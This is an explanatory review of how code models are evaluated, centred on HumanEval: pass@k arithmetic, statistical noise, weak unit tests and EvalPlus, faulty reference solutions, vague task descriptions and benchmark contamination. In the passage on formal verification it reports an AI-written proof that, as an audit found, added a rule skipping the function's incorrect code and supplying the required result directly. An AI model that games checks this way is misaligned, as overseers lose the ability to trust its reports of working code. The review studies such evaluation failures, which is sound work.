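# Fixed Coding Benchmarks and Practitioner Preference in the Evaluation of Code Models

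## What does a HumanEval score measure?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from requests in ordinary language. Companies and researchers usually compare such models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and for several years the standard one was HumanEval. OpenAI released it in 2021 together with Codex, an early code model whose production version powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. HumanEval consists of 164 short, self-contained problems in Python. The model writes each function from a description, and a scoring program checks it with tests the model has not seen. A score of 90% means that a single attempt by the model passes the tests 90% of the time, on average over the 164 problems.

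### Running the code instead of comparing it

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference answer. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced Codex and HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued that resemblance is a poor guide to whether a program works. A task has an enormous number of correct solutions, and many look nothing like the reference answer. They also computed BLEU scores for Codex's answers. For the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, so a higher score did not reliably indicate a working program.

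HumanEval relies on unit tests instead. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. The tests are meant to establish functional correctness, which is whether the code behaves as required. Chen and colleagues thought the best argument for this method was that programmers already judge code this way, and some teams write the tests before the code. The method is risky because a program that nobody has read may damage the machine that runs it. OpenAI therefore ran Codex's answers in a sealed-off environment. It also disabled the line that executes programs in its public scoring software, so that users have to read a warning before they switch it on.

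OpenAI's staff wrote all 164 problems by hand. OpenAI had trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files, collected in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub projects, so a problem copied from the web might already be in the training data along with its solution. Chen and colleagues note that more than ten public GitHub projects contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that supplied part of another benchmark of the time. Writing new problems avoided this for the models of 2021. The protection was bound to weaken, because OpenAI also published HumanEval on GitHub. In its description of the dataset, OpenAI warns that later training data will probably include HumanEval, a problem researchers call contamination.

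### One problem from prompt to verdict

In one problem from the 2021 paper, the model must write a function that sums the odd elements in even positions of a list. It receives a header, `def solution(lst):`, which names the function and its input, followed by a docstring, the plain-English description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. The docstring describes the task and gives three examples, the first of which is that the list [5, 8, 7, 1] should yield 12. Python counts positions from 0, so the 5 is in position 0 and the 7 is in position 2. Both are odd, and they add up to 12. The docstring doesn't include this counting convention, so the model has to have learned it already or infer it from the examples.

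The model then continues the text. Codex's successful continuation was a single line that returns the sum of every element `lst[i]` whose position `i` meets the condition `i % 2 == 0` and whose value meets the condition `lst[i] % 2 == 1`. `%` gives the remainder after division, so the first condition selects even positions and the second selects odd elements.

Next, the scoring program runs this function on seven lists. Three are the examples from the docstring and four are new, among them [30, 13, 23, 32], for which the right answer is 23. The function fails if it returns a wrong value for any list or runs past the time limit. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, few enough that some wrong programs pass.

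The same problem also shows why textual similarity fails as a measure of correctness. OpenAI's own solution goes through the list with a different Python command, so its wording differs from Codex's line, but it always returns the same result. Changing Codex's `i % 2 == 0` to `i % 2 == 1` alters only one character and would barely affect a text comparison, but the function would then add up the odd elements in odd positions. For [5, 8, 7, 1] it would return 1 and fail the first test.

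The largest version of Codex, with 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had a 17% chance of passing on this problem in one attempt. Its chance was 90% on a problem that required adding 1 to each number in a list, and 0.5% on one that required decoding a scrambled string.

### From single attempts to pass@k

Since a model picks its words partly at random, one attempt per problem gives a noisy score. HumanEval results therefore use pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. In an earlier version, researchers generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Chen and colleagues found that this count varied too much from run to run, so they replaced it with an estimate from a larger pool of programs.

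Suppose the model has an unknown chance p of solving a certain problem in one attempt. Then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the quantity to estimate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Generate n programs, where n is at least k, and let c be the number that pass. Now imagine drawing k programs from these n without putting any back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n − c, k) of them contain nothing but failures. The share of draws with at least one success is

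1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the average of this number over all problems is the reported pass@k.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the whole experiment it averages out at the true value. Any group of k programs consists of independent attempts, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of all possible groups that fail. Averaging over the groups does not change the expected value, even though they overlap, so the fraction's expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues get the same result by summing over the binomial distribution of c. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate.

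With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 and C(10, 5) = 252, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Substituting the observed success rate, 0.3, for p is simpler but gives a lower estimate, 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. It is lower because the substitution treats programs as drawn with replacement, so the same failed program can appear more than once in a group of five.

The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. A model whose p is exactly 0.3 has a pass@5 of 0.832, and the shortcut gives that value when three programs in a batch of ten succeed. But the number of successes varies, with one in some batches and five in others. Averaged over all batches of ten, the shortcut gives 0.760, while the unbiased formula gives 0.832. The underestimate is larger when one generates fewer programs, so a developer who used the shortcut could raise a reported score just by generating more samples. Chen and colleagues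 found that some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* sets n, the number of samples per problem, at 200 and lets k go up to 100. The worked example in *human-eval*, OpenAI's public scoring software, also uses 200 samples for each of the 164 problems, so it runs 32,800 programs. The software omits pass@k if any problem has fewer than k samples.

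A high pass@k at large k is useful only if someone can tell which of the k programs is correct. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best sample. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct stand-alone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose from 100 samples. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%. This last setting is much closer to that of a programmer who wants a suggestion for a function that has no tests yet.

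The best temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, also depends on k. For a mid-sized Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied outputs help when only one of a hundred samples has to pass. A HumanEval score therefore depends on the model's settings as well as the model.

### What the average hides

Most published scores are pass@1, and two models can reach the same pass@1 in very different ways. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) describes a model A that has a 50% chance of solving each problem and a model B that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts at a problem, A fails all ten only once in 1,024 cases, so its pass@10 is 99.9%, while B's is still 50%.

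Whether A or B is better depends on the use. Someone with good tests and cheap computing would take A and filter its answers. Someone who has to accept the first answer might well prefer B, because it gives the same result each time and a user can learn where it fails. Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. If that fraction is 80%, A scores zero and B scores 50%.

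Real models come surprisingly close to this. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts by each of 18 models at 507 simulated business tasks, such as handling an insurance customer's request. Two of the models nearly tied at pass@1:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
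| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |

These problems are not from HumanEval, but the arithmetic is the same for any benchmark that averages passes and failures. The two numbers can also move in opposite directions when a developer trains a model further. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives this as its reason for reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256.

### How much of a difference is noise

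HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 percentage points. Any further error in a score depends on what the score is used to estimate. If someone cared only about these 164 functions, the only error would come from randomness in the model's answers, which more attempts would average out. But hardly anyone needs these functions, and the score is useful mainly as an indication of how the model would do on similar problems.

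Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger, unseen population of similar problems. This assumption is generous for HumanEval, because OpenAI's staff did not draw its problems at random. Under the assumption, if a model with one attempt per problem solves a share s of n problems, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 90% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 85.4% to 94.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such error bars tend to be too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, so 2.3 points is probably an underestimate.

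If the scores of two such models have independent standard errors of 2.3 points each, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.3 points and must reach about 6.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem usually gives a smaller standard error. Both models are tested on the same problems and tend to fail the same ones, so part of the error from the choice of problems is common to both scores and cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

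The standard error of the gap between two models depends on how much their failures overlap. In a hypothetical case, model A solves 148 of the 164 problems (90.2%) and model B solves 153 (93.3%), a gap of 3 points. If their failures were independent, their results would differ on about 25 problems, with B solving 15 that A fails and A solving 10 that B fails. The standard error would then be 3 points, about as large as the gap. If B instead solved everything A solves and five more problems, the standard error would be 1.3 points. Even this is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on only five problems, and the chance that five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side is 1 in 16.

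Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest detectable gap between two models' HumanEval scores when both solve about half the problems. The gap is 11 points when comparing overall scores, 8 points when comparing results problem by problem, and 2 to 4 points when also averaging over many attempts per problem. Published score tables rarely allow the last two comparisons because they give only one number per model. A model's score can also shift by about 2 points between single runs. In the experiments for *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which used HumanEval+, a version with the same problems but more tests, GPT-4o-mini solved 137 of the 164 problems in one run and 140 in another.

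### From 28.8% to the ceiling

In 2021, the largest Codex model scored 28.8% at pass@1. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from 2020, scored 0%, and GPT-J, an open model whose training data included some code, scored 11.4%. Chen and colleagues wrote that a strong student who had completed an introductory computer science course should be able to solve more of the problems than Codex.

That stopped being true of newer models within a few years. On the public leaderboard for HumanEval+, which is harder to pass, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 70.7% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 87.2%. On the original problems and tests, the results table in OpenAI's *simple-evals* lists o3-mini-high, a model from early 2025, at 97.6%, which leaves four problems unsolved. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports almost the same score, 97.4%, for the best single model on the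 Python part of HumanEval-X, a version in several programming languages.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, describes HumanEval as saturated and attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the dataset. If that is right, a model whose score rises from 97% to 99% may only be getting better at guessing which answers a faulty test accepts.

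*One Success Isn't Reliability* again provides the most detailed recent measurement, reporting five attempts per problem on HumanEval+ by eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scores ranged from 90.7% for o3-pro to 95.2% for Claude Opus 5, a difference of about seven problems, with GPT-6 Astra at 94.8%. The 95% intervals of the highest- and lowest-scoring models overlap, although a problem-by-problem comparison might still show a difference between them. On the simulated business tasks, the same eight models ranged from 19.3% to 66.5%. Those tasks require other skills, such as asking a customer for missing details and following a company's rules, so one should not expect the two sets of scores to match. But o3-pro scored 3 percentage points below GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+ and 46 points below it on the business tasks, so anyone who chose between them on HumanEval+ alone would have had little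 warning of the larger gap.

A programmer choosing among the leading models can also try them. A preference judgement is a person's choice of the better of two or more model outputs. For example, an engineer might give two models the same request, read or run both answers, and keep one. This needs no reference solution or unit tests, so it also works for requests whose answers no test could check, and the engineer can weigh whatever matters for the job, including readability. People compared code models by hand before HumanEval existed. Chen and colleagues mention that others had already tried GPT-J and a related model, GPT-Neo, on programming and found them better than the existing GPT systems. The HumanEval scores then confirmed this.

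## Can a wrong program pass the tests?

A program that fails a correct unit test is wrong, but passing the test doesn't show that the program works on any other input. HumanEval's original tests are few and mostly simple, and many wrong programs pass them.

Problem 58 asks for a function that takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examines ChatGPT's answer. The function finds the common elements and sorts them correctly, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back to a list. This loses the sorting, because a set is a Python data type that holds each element once and in no guaranteed order.

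The original tests miss this because of how Python stores small numbers. The usual version of Python keeps a small set in a table with eight slots and normally puts a whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by 8. It then reads the slots in order, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out sorted. The expected answers in two of the original tests are [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and the function passes both. One of the tests that Liu and colleagues added uses [6, 8, 1] for both lists. The function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8] because 8 goes into slot 0.

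### How EvalPlus makes new tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates tests automatically, and used it to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+. HumanEval+ averages 764 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original. The original average drops to 7.3 without the four problems that have more than 100 tests each.

Every new test needs an input and the right output for it. EvalPlus gets its first inputs, called seeds, from a language model, ChatGPT. The prompt contains the problem's reference solution (the correct program that comes with it), some existing test inputs, and a request for interesting new ones. This yields about 30 seeds per problem. A language model is useful because some problems accept only special inputs, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce. But using one to write a thousand inputs for every problem would be too slow and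 expensive.

EvalPlus therefore makes the rest by type-aware mutation, which means small random changes suited to the data type. A whole number goes up or down by 1, and a piece of text loses or repeats a part. A list can lose or repeat an item, or one of its items can change by the same rules, so [6, 7, 1] may become [6, 8, 1]. EvalPlus adds each valid result to the seeds, so later rounds can change it further. The target is 1,000 new inputs per problem within an hour.

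Some of these inputs make no sense for the problem. If a description is meant only for positive numbers, it may not specify what a program should do with −3, and two correct programs may treat that input differently. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract is a line of code such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates it.

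EvalPlus runs the reference solution on the input to find the right output. It then runs the model's program on the same input and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences in decimal numbers. The program also fails if it takes more than four times as long as the reference solution, but it always gets at least 0.2 seconds per test.

Most of the 764 tests are redundant. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests, 76.2% on the full extended set, and 78.0% on a reduced set of only 16 tests per problem, including the original ones. The choice of which tests to add matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues added just enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution (each way an "if" can go) that the full set runs. This took fewer than two extra tests per problem, but GPT-4 still scored 86.0%, so most of its errors went unnoticed. Adding about four tests per problem that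 had caught wrong programs by other models lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%, which suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes.

### Lower scores and a changed ranking

Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both versions, and nearly every score fell. The largest drop was 19.3% at pass@1 and 28.9% at pass@100. These are relative drops, so a score of 50% that falls by 20% ends up at 40%. GPT-4's programs passed the original tests on 145 problems and the extended tests on 125, so the extended tests rejected 20 programs that the original tests had accepted, or about one in seven.

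Reading the code also reveals some of these errors. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports that a manual check of six models' answers found 19 wrong programs that had passed HumanEval's tests. That is fewer than EvalPlus rejected for GPT-4 alone. The models were not the same, and a human reader might forgive a failure on an odd input, but the difference suggests that one round of reading misses many wrong programs.

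Liu and colleagues argue that weak tests raise some models' scores more than others, which changes how the models compare. In their main example, two open models, which anyone can download, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. They measured pass@1 in two ways. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text and gives one answer per problem. In sampling, the score is an average over 200 answers.

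| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval+, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | HumanEval+, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |

The ranking changes only in the greedy scores, and the change is small. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama is six problems ahead of ChatGPT, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which tied with ChatGPT on the original, is two ahead. Differences of this size are well within the noise of a benchmark with 164 problems. In the sampled scores, the order is the same on both versions, with Phind-CodeLlama first and WizardCoder-CodeLlama last. That comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers sampled ChatGPT at a single temperature but used the best score from four temperatures for the open models.

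There is better evidence that the drop differs between models. Phind-CodeLlama lost between 4 and 5 points on both measures, while ChatGPT lost 7 on one and 10 on the other. So when two models are a few points apart on the original tests, weak tests could account for the whole gap.

### Errors in the reference solutions

EvalPlus takes every expected output from the reference solution, so a faulty reference would produce faulty tests. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to each problem, compared it with OpenAI's, and found faults in 18 of OpenAI's 164 reference solutions (11%). Ten had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

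Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. One line of OpenAI's solution should reject days below 1 or above 30 in April, June, September and November:

`if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so this line rejects every day above 30, whatever the month. The function therefore treats 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. Brackets around the two conditions on the day would fix it.

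This error probably had little effect on HumanEval scores, because none of the original tests exposes it and a correct program could still pass. In HumanEval+, a correct program would have failed every test with a date on the 31st if the faulty reference had generated the expected outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the reference solutions before generating any expected outputs.

Their replacements needed repairs too. EvalPlus's release notes list fixes to the contracts, inputs or reference solutions of nearly 20 HumanEval problems after the first release. Problem 32 appears in the notes for three releases. It asks for a point at which a polynomial equals zero, and since some polynomials have several such points, a correct answer may differ from the reference's. Dong (2026) still had to leave this problem out of *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* because the reference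 solution failed the problem's own tests in his set-up.

Such repairs can change scores noticeably. EvalPlus also extended MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks from Google, into MBPP+. When the project removed 21 broken tasks from MBPP+ in 2024, it told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 points. Two published scores may therefore differ only because they come from different versions of the tests.

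### When the problem statement is vague

Extra tests concentrate on unusual inputs, which a short description is most likely to leave unspecified. A program can then fail because it is based on a different interpretation of the description from the reference solution. Contracts remove some of these cases, but only where someone has noticed the gap in the description.

One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, whereas the tests expect the largest whole number. Many more tests based on the same reference solution would reject these programs more often, but would not show that the model misread the task.

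Dong tried to estimate how common this is. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,080 programs for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems with access to the original tests, and 110 of them passed those tests but failed the extended ones. For 68 of the 110, two AI raters both judged that the problem's text does not specify the output that the extended tests expect. This figure is rough, because no human checked the ratings and one of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study. In an earlier rating of 57 of these programs, which used different instructions, most of the failures were attributed to edge cases that the original tests did not cover.

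MBPP probably accounts for more of these cases than HumanEval. Richter and Papadakis counted the problems on which a model's ten attempts all behaved alike and all failed, a sign that the model had settled on one wrong reading of the description. This happened on 10 to 16% of MBPP+ problems, depending on the model, and on about 3% of HumanEval+ problems for some models. HumanEval's descriptions include worked examples, which make up for some vagueness. When the descriptions were made deliberately ambiguous, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 79.7% to 44.0% on MBPP+, but only from 92.9% to 87.9% on HumanEval+.

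A mathematical proof that a program is correct would cover every input, including those that 764 tests leave out. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports formal specifications and proofs, written by AI, for all 164 HumanEval tasks. But someone still has to turn the description into a formal statement and choose an interpretation where the description is vague. A proof can also be flawed. An audit caught one with an added rule that skipped the function's incorrect code and supplied the required result directly.

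### HumanEval+ in 2025 and 2026

The 26 models of 2023 are out of date, and the leading models have since scored above 90% on HumanEval+ too. In Richter and Papadakis's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 92.9% of the problems with one attempt and only 95.7% with 25, which left about seven problems that it never solved. These failures could come from a real weakness of the model, but vague problem descriptions and faulty tests could also cause them.

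The errors that strong models still make may no longer be the kind that EvalPlus was designed to catch. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) covers five models, including GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 24 of the problems. Of the models' 360 first attempts, 22 failed. The failures were ordinary mistakes in logic, such as a loop that stopped one number too early, rather than neglected edge cases. With so few problems and failures, this evidence is only suggestive.

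HumanEval+ remains informative for weaker models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports scores from 34.1% to 78.0% for four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers also use it to evaluate models with less common designs. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which studies language models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, reports 57.9% for one earlier model of this type and 20.1% for another. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which a model revises its code over a conversation, checks the results with the EvalPlus tests because the original tests let wrong programs through.

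Better tests don't make scores from different studies comparable, because the prompt and the scoring software also affect the scores. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave the HumanEval+ problems to five OpenAI models with 27 wordings of the request. One model, o3-mini, scored 59.8% with a plain request and 91.5% with the best wording, a far larger difference than the extended tests made for any model in 2023. The researchers suggest that a prescribed answer format helps the model's hidden reasoning. Their software also has to find the program inside each free-form answer, and failures to do so could lower the plain score too. *No Second Run* (2026), which still uses HumanEval and EvalPlus to assess a newly trained model, deals with the same problem by trying several prompts for one competitor, Gemma, and reporting its best score.

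HumanEval+ also shares HumanEval's vulnerability to contamination, because a model that has memorised a correct solution will pass 764 tests as easily as ten. According to the notes to EvalPlus's leaderboard, the companies that supply the models are responsible for keeping the problems out of their training data.

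## How do benchmark answers reach the training data, and how much do they raise scores?

HumanEval is hard to keep out of a training set because copies are common online. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for text from each of its 164 problems. Every problem appeared at least 43 times, and the median was 99. Many of the matches were exact, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset. A company that collects training code from GitHub also collects these copies, unless its filters remove them.

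Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere describe three ways a benchmark can influence a model: direct copies of it in the training data, synthetic training data, and the choice of which version to release.

### Copies, synthetic data and model selection

Direct copies can also come from a company's own customers. Customers who test a model over the internet send the benchmark's problems to the company, which may later train on some of those requests. The wording may have changed by then, so a filter is less likely to recognise the problems.

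To check whether one commercial model had seen HumanEval, Matton and colleagues gave it the beginnings of several problem descriptions. The one for the function `is_happy` broke off in the middle of the phrase "check if the string". The model generated HumanEval's own definition of a happy string, which is one that has at least three letters and in which every three consecutive letters are distinct. That definition can't be worked out from the function's name.

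Synthetic data is training material written by a language model. A model that has seen HumanEval may reproduce its problems in new words, and another model may then train on them. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval with evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of about 110,000 examples, and found a closely similar example for most HumanEval problems. When they added evol-instruct to the training of Cohere's model Command R, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, while its score on a set of new problems stayed the same. The overlap may come from leakage, but there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, and a large enough synthetic set may cover most of them without any copying.

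Model selection can raise a score even if no test problem is in the training data. Developers train many versions of a model, and if they release the one with the best HumanEval score, they are partly selecting for luck. If ten equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that works. Their evidence is weaker for this route than for the other two. They point out that some models rank higher on HumanEval than on new problems, but leaked problems would have the same effect.

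### LBPP, a replacement set

The new set, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval, with a median of four tests each. Matton and colleagues hired people with programming contest experience to write them. The writers could take ideas from textbooks that are not freely available online, but they could not copy exercises from the web or from a language model. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposed problems as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

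All 28 models in the comparison scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, by up to 43 percentage points. Six of them show the range:

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 40% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 34% | 8 | 14 |
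| Qwen 2 72B | 74% | 42% | 11 | 7 |

The drop is poor evidence of leakage because LBPP is hard by design. Its writers had to find problems that a strong Cohere model failed. The changes in rank are more informative, though many are within the noise. Qwen 2's 8-point lead over Claude 3 Haiku, for example, is only about one and a half standard errors. Mistral Large is a clearer case, because it was 2 points ahead of GPT-4o on HumanEval and 13 points behind on LBPP, and the latter gap is more than twice its standard error. But the model may just be worse at harder problems.

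Matton and colleagues published LBPP in full, although they expected it to leak as HumanEval had. They thought an open set was more valuable than a hidden one because nobody else could inspect the failures on a hidden set.

### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test problems, usually by looking for shared runs of text. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 consecutive words for GPT-3 and 50 consecutive characters for GPT-4. It reported that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data.

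Rewording defeats this filter. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems with different names, coding styles and implementations. They also translated them into other programming languages. A search for ten shared words found none of the rewritten problems. The researchers then trained two versions of CodeLlama, an open code model, on the results and tested them on the original HumanEval:

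| Extra training | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Original test problems | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% in the same comparison. The extra training consisted only of disguised test problems, so this is an extreme case. It shows how much someone could raise a score by cheating without triggering the usual filter, but test problems leaked by accident would normally make up a much smaller share of the training data.

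Yang and colleagues propose a filter that finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test problem, then uses GPT-4 to judge whether any of them is the same problem. It caught nearly all the reworded and translated problems, but the trial was fairly easy because the pairs GPT-4 had to reject were random.

Another approach compares the structure of programs. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two open training sets, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. For each solution, they kept the 500 stretches of code that needed the fewest character changes to match it. They then compared these with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' programs that ignores variable and function names. They counted a problem as seen if either the character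 comparison or Dolos found a perfect match.

Text similarity and structural similarity each catch cases that the other misses. In one file, somebody had turned most lines of a solution into comments, which Python ignores, so the text similarity was 91 out of 100 but the structural similarity was 0. Structural comparison also produces false alarms. One MBPP function counts the numbers in a list that are zero or above, and Dolos rated it a perfect match for a function that counts the numbers that are zero or below. The two differ in a single comparison sign. However, Riddell and colleagues searched for only one solution per problem, so they would have missed a page that solves it in a different way.

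Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used the broadest definition, counting a training example if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. They searched the data of Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, and had other language models judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one match that met this definition. Each standard filter they tried, including those that the makers of Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 describe, removed less than 0.3% of the MBPP matches.

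The share of a benchmark that has "leaked" therefore depends heavily on the definition:

| Benchmark | Training set | What counted as a match | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | The Pile | Same text or structure as the reference solution | 12.2% |
| HumanEval | The Stack | Same text or structure as the reference solution | 18.9% |
| HumanEval | RedPajama (16 GB sample) | Same problem reworded | 8.5% |
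| HumanEval | CodeAlpaca (synthetic) | Same problem reworded | 12.8% |
| MBPP | The Pile | Same text or structure as the reference solution | 3.6% |
| MBPP | The Stack | Same text or structure as the reference solution | 20.8% |
| MBPP | Olmo 3's data (partly sampled) | Any example that teaches the solution | 100% |

*MHPP* (2024) reports that another leakage tool flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems, and suggests this is because the people who wrote MBPP were allowed to consult the internet. Under the broadest definitions of a match, it is debatable whether matches should be called "contamination". For example, one of the matches in Olmo 3's data is a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any programming course might include.

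### Asking a model to recite the test

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in what a model writes. The `is_happy` prompt is one example. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the prompt contains no part of the problem the model might recall. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved HumanEval problems and one to solve, and let them keep writing after the answer.

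Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered HumanEval problem 66, then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order with OpenAI's reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble" from one of the descriptions. A problem counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole description and the whole reference solution exactly, apart from spacing and capital letters. By this standard, 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked into ERNIE, 73.8% into Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% into DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% into Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base.

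A positive result is strong evidence of leakage, but a negative result does little to rule it out. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model trained on reworded problems has no original text to reproduce. The strict matching rule also misses many leaked problems. On HumanEval+, only 6.1% of the same problems counted as leaked into ERNIE, probably because EvalPlus's replacement solutions differ from the ones ERNIE reproduced.

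*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports scores in which every leaked problem counts as wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, and MiMo's from 98.8% to 25.8%. These lower scores are lower bounds on ability, because a model that can reproduce a leaked solution to an easy exercise might well have solved it unaided. The leak could therefore have raised each score by anything from zero to the full drop.

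Similar probes work on agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. One task asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden tests check the range of each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four ranges, although the task never mentions them. Music textbooks give typical ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. But an automatic judge found hidden test rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

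### Dated problems and LiveCodeBench

The remaining method is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench* for this purpose. They collected 612 problems from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024 on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded the date of each contest. As new contests take place, they can add problems that no existing model has seen.

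Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their cutoff or release date. One of DeepSeek's base models, released in September 2023, fell from a pass@1 of about 60% on problems from May of that year to about zero on those from September. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. The monthly figures are noisy because two months of LeetCode contests yield only about 40 problems. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed roughly level. Leaked LeetCode solutions would explain the difference between the sites, but so would a run of harder LeetCode contests.

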